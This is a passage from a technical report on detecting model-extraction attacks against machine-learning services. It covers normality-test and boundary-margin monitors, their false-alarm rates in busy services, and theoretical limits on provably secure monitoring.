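Here d₍₁₎, d₍₂₎ and so on are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect the spacing expected from a normal distribution. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. Once the monitor has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and raises an alarm if W is below a chosen threshold.

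The experiments used two neural networks, one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. The researchers simulated 30 honest clients who each sent 6,000 images, including random images and images from other datasets. They counted a false alarm whenever a block of 50 honest queries triggered at least one alert. The table shows how many queries each attack made before it triggered an alarm.

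| Network | Threshold | False alarms | Attack that ends in line searches | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 and 130 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 and 550, one missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 and 480, one missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430, 440 and 440 |

The last row leaves out one group of honest clients, who sent series of photographs taken while approaching a sign, as a self-driving car would. These clients set off many false alarms at a threshold of 0.94. The right threshold therefore depends on how honest clients behave, which the owner has to learn from a period with no attacks.

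The attack that ends in line searches began with 5,000 random queries, and the alarm came after 5,020, soon after the searches started. That was early enough to protect a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, but the careful attack on a linear SVM with 100 features needs only slightly more queries in total. An attacker who used line searches from the beginning would probably trigger the alarm much earlier, though the detection experiments included no linear model. The test also needs 100 distances, which is too many to protect a small SVM, since 61 labels may be enough to copy a model with ten features.

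Newer attacks on neural networks are harder to recognise. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that distances between malicious queries still fit a normal distribution less well than distances between honest queries, but that the difference is now subtle. Older attacks combined genuine images with constructed ones, which produced the clusters that the normality test relies on.

### Closeness to the boundary

Digital watermarking has a similar problem. A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image or recording, for instance to identify illegal copies, and a detector reports whether a file contains it. By repeatedly altering a file and querying the detector, an attacker can find the boundary between marked and unmarked files and use it to estimate the pattern. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) point out in *Forgotten Siblings* that this is the same task as extracting a classifier from its labels.

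Watermarking researchers had already found that randomising a detector's answers hinders such attacks without stopping them, and had turned to monitoring. One of their methods counts the queries that fall close to the boundary. Quiring and colleagues adapted it to decision trees by placing a margin around the edges of every leaf and setting its width from the distribution of the training data there. The monitor computes the ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it for each leaf, and raises an alarm if the average over all leaves exceeds 0.3.

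They tested the monitor on five small datasets of 150 to 1,599 records. They used half of each dataset to train the tree and set the margins, and the other half to stand in for an honest user's queries. The attacker used Tramèr and colleagues' method for stealing trees. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

Without a monitor, the attacker recovered every tree completely, using between 108 and 9,615 queries. With the monitor, the service blocked the attacker after 38 to 978 queries, by which point the attacker had recovered 9% to 20% of the leaves. When the service instead answered at random after the monitor raised an alarm, the attacker sent a million queries and learned nothing more.

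No honest user's ratio exceeded 0.2, so there were no false alarms. However, the test included only 25 honest users, from five repetitions on each of five datasets. Even if the runs were independent, a true false-alarm rate of 10% could still produce this result.

The monitor also depends on the attacker lacking realistic data. Quiring and colleagues tested attackers who adapted to the margin. Those with no training data recovered all of the smallest tree but only 8% to 48% of the leaves of the other four. Those who knew half of the training data could recover every leaf of all five trees.

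They suggest the method would work for SVMs but did not test this. The method would be easy to implement for a linear SVM because the owner can compute each query's distance from the boundary directly. Suppose the margin extends 0.25 on each side and an attacker bisects an interval of length 4. The fourth midpoint is at most 0.25 from the crossing and every later one is closer, so at least seven of the first ten queries fall inside the margin. If only 2% of honest queries fall there, a simple bisection attack should be easy to spot within a few dozen queries.

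### False alarms in a busy service

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a service receives many queries. In the linear example, the owner might raise an alarm when at least six of 50 queries fall inside the margin. If honest queries are independent, about one in 2,100 blocks of 50 would trigger this alarm by chance. A service with 1,000 honest customers who each send 500 queries a day would process 10,000 blocks and raise about five false alarms daily. At the 0.6% rate from the traffic-sign experiment, it would raise about 60.

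Honest queries are often not independent, which makes them harder to distinguish from an attack. A loan applicant may lower the requested amount step by step until the answer changes, which is a line search even though the applicant is not trying to recover the boundary. A customer who uses the service only for doubtful cases will send most queries close to the boundary. Blocking such users automatically would harm the people who most need the service, so it is better to use an alarm to start a review or tighten a cap.

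The owner can't remove this conflict just by choosing a better threshold. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on the detection rate of defences that compare new queries with stored ones, and show how these limits relate to the false-alarm rate. Their analysis concerns attacks that try to evade a classifier, but an owner monitoring for extraction faces the same kind of trade-off between detection and false alarms.

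### Queries that look ordinary

Monitors detect unusual queries, so they can't stop a user who sends ordinary ones, receives correct labels and trains a copy on them. Under a perfect monitor, an attacker copying a linear SVM with 100 features to within 1% error would need roughly 10,000 ordinary queries instead of 664 chosen ones. At 500 queries a day, the attack would take twenty days instead of two.

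The delay is much shorter for an attacker who can accept a rougher copy. A copy with 10% error takes about 1,000 ordinary queries, or two days, and is often accurate enough for evasion. Some honest customers will also collect 10,000 labels through normal use, which is enough to train a copy. The provider cannot tell from their queries whether they intend to train one.

Researchers have also asked whether a monitor could provably protect a model. The monitor would need to be complete, meaning that it lets honest users work freely, and sound, meaning that it stops anyone who tries to learn the model by choosing queries cleverly. Users who got past such a monitor would learn no more than they could from random, ordinary examples. If no efficient program could learn the model from those examples, the model would be provably safe from efficient attackers.

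Linear SVMs don't meet this last condition, so even a flawless monitor could not make one provably safe. A linear program can quickly find a boundary that fits any set of consistent labels, and with enough examples that boundary will be close to the real one.

Theorists have shown that, for some more complicated models, no efficient monitor can be both complete and sound. The proof covers models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. It constructs attacks that get past every efficient monitor that meets a basic form of completeness, and these attacks do not adapt their queries to earlier answers.

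The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The task is to find a secret set of positions in a bit string from random examples. Each example is a string labelled by whether it has an odd number of ones in those positions, but some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe that every method takes a very long time on large cases, though nobody has proved it. If they are wrong, the impossibility result no longer follows, but a linear SVM can be learned from ordinary queries either way.
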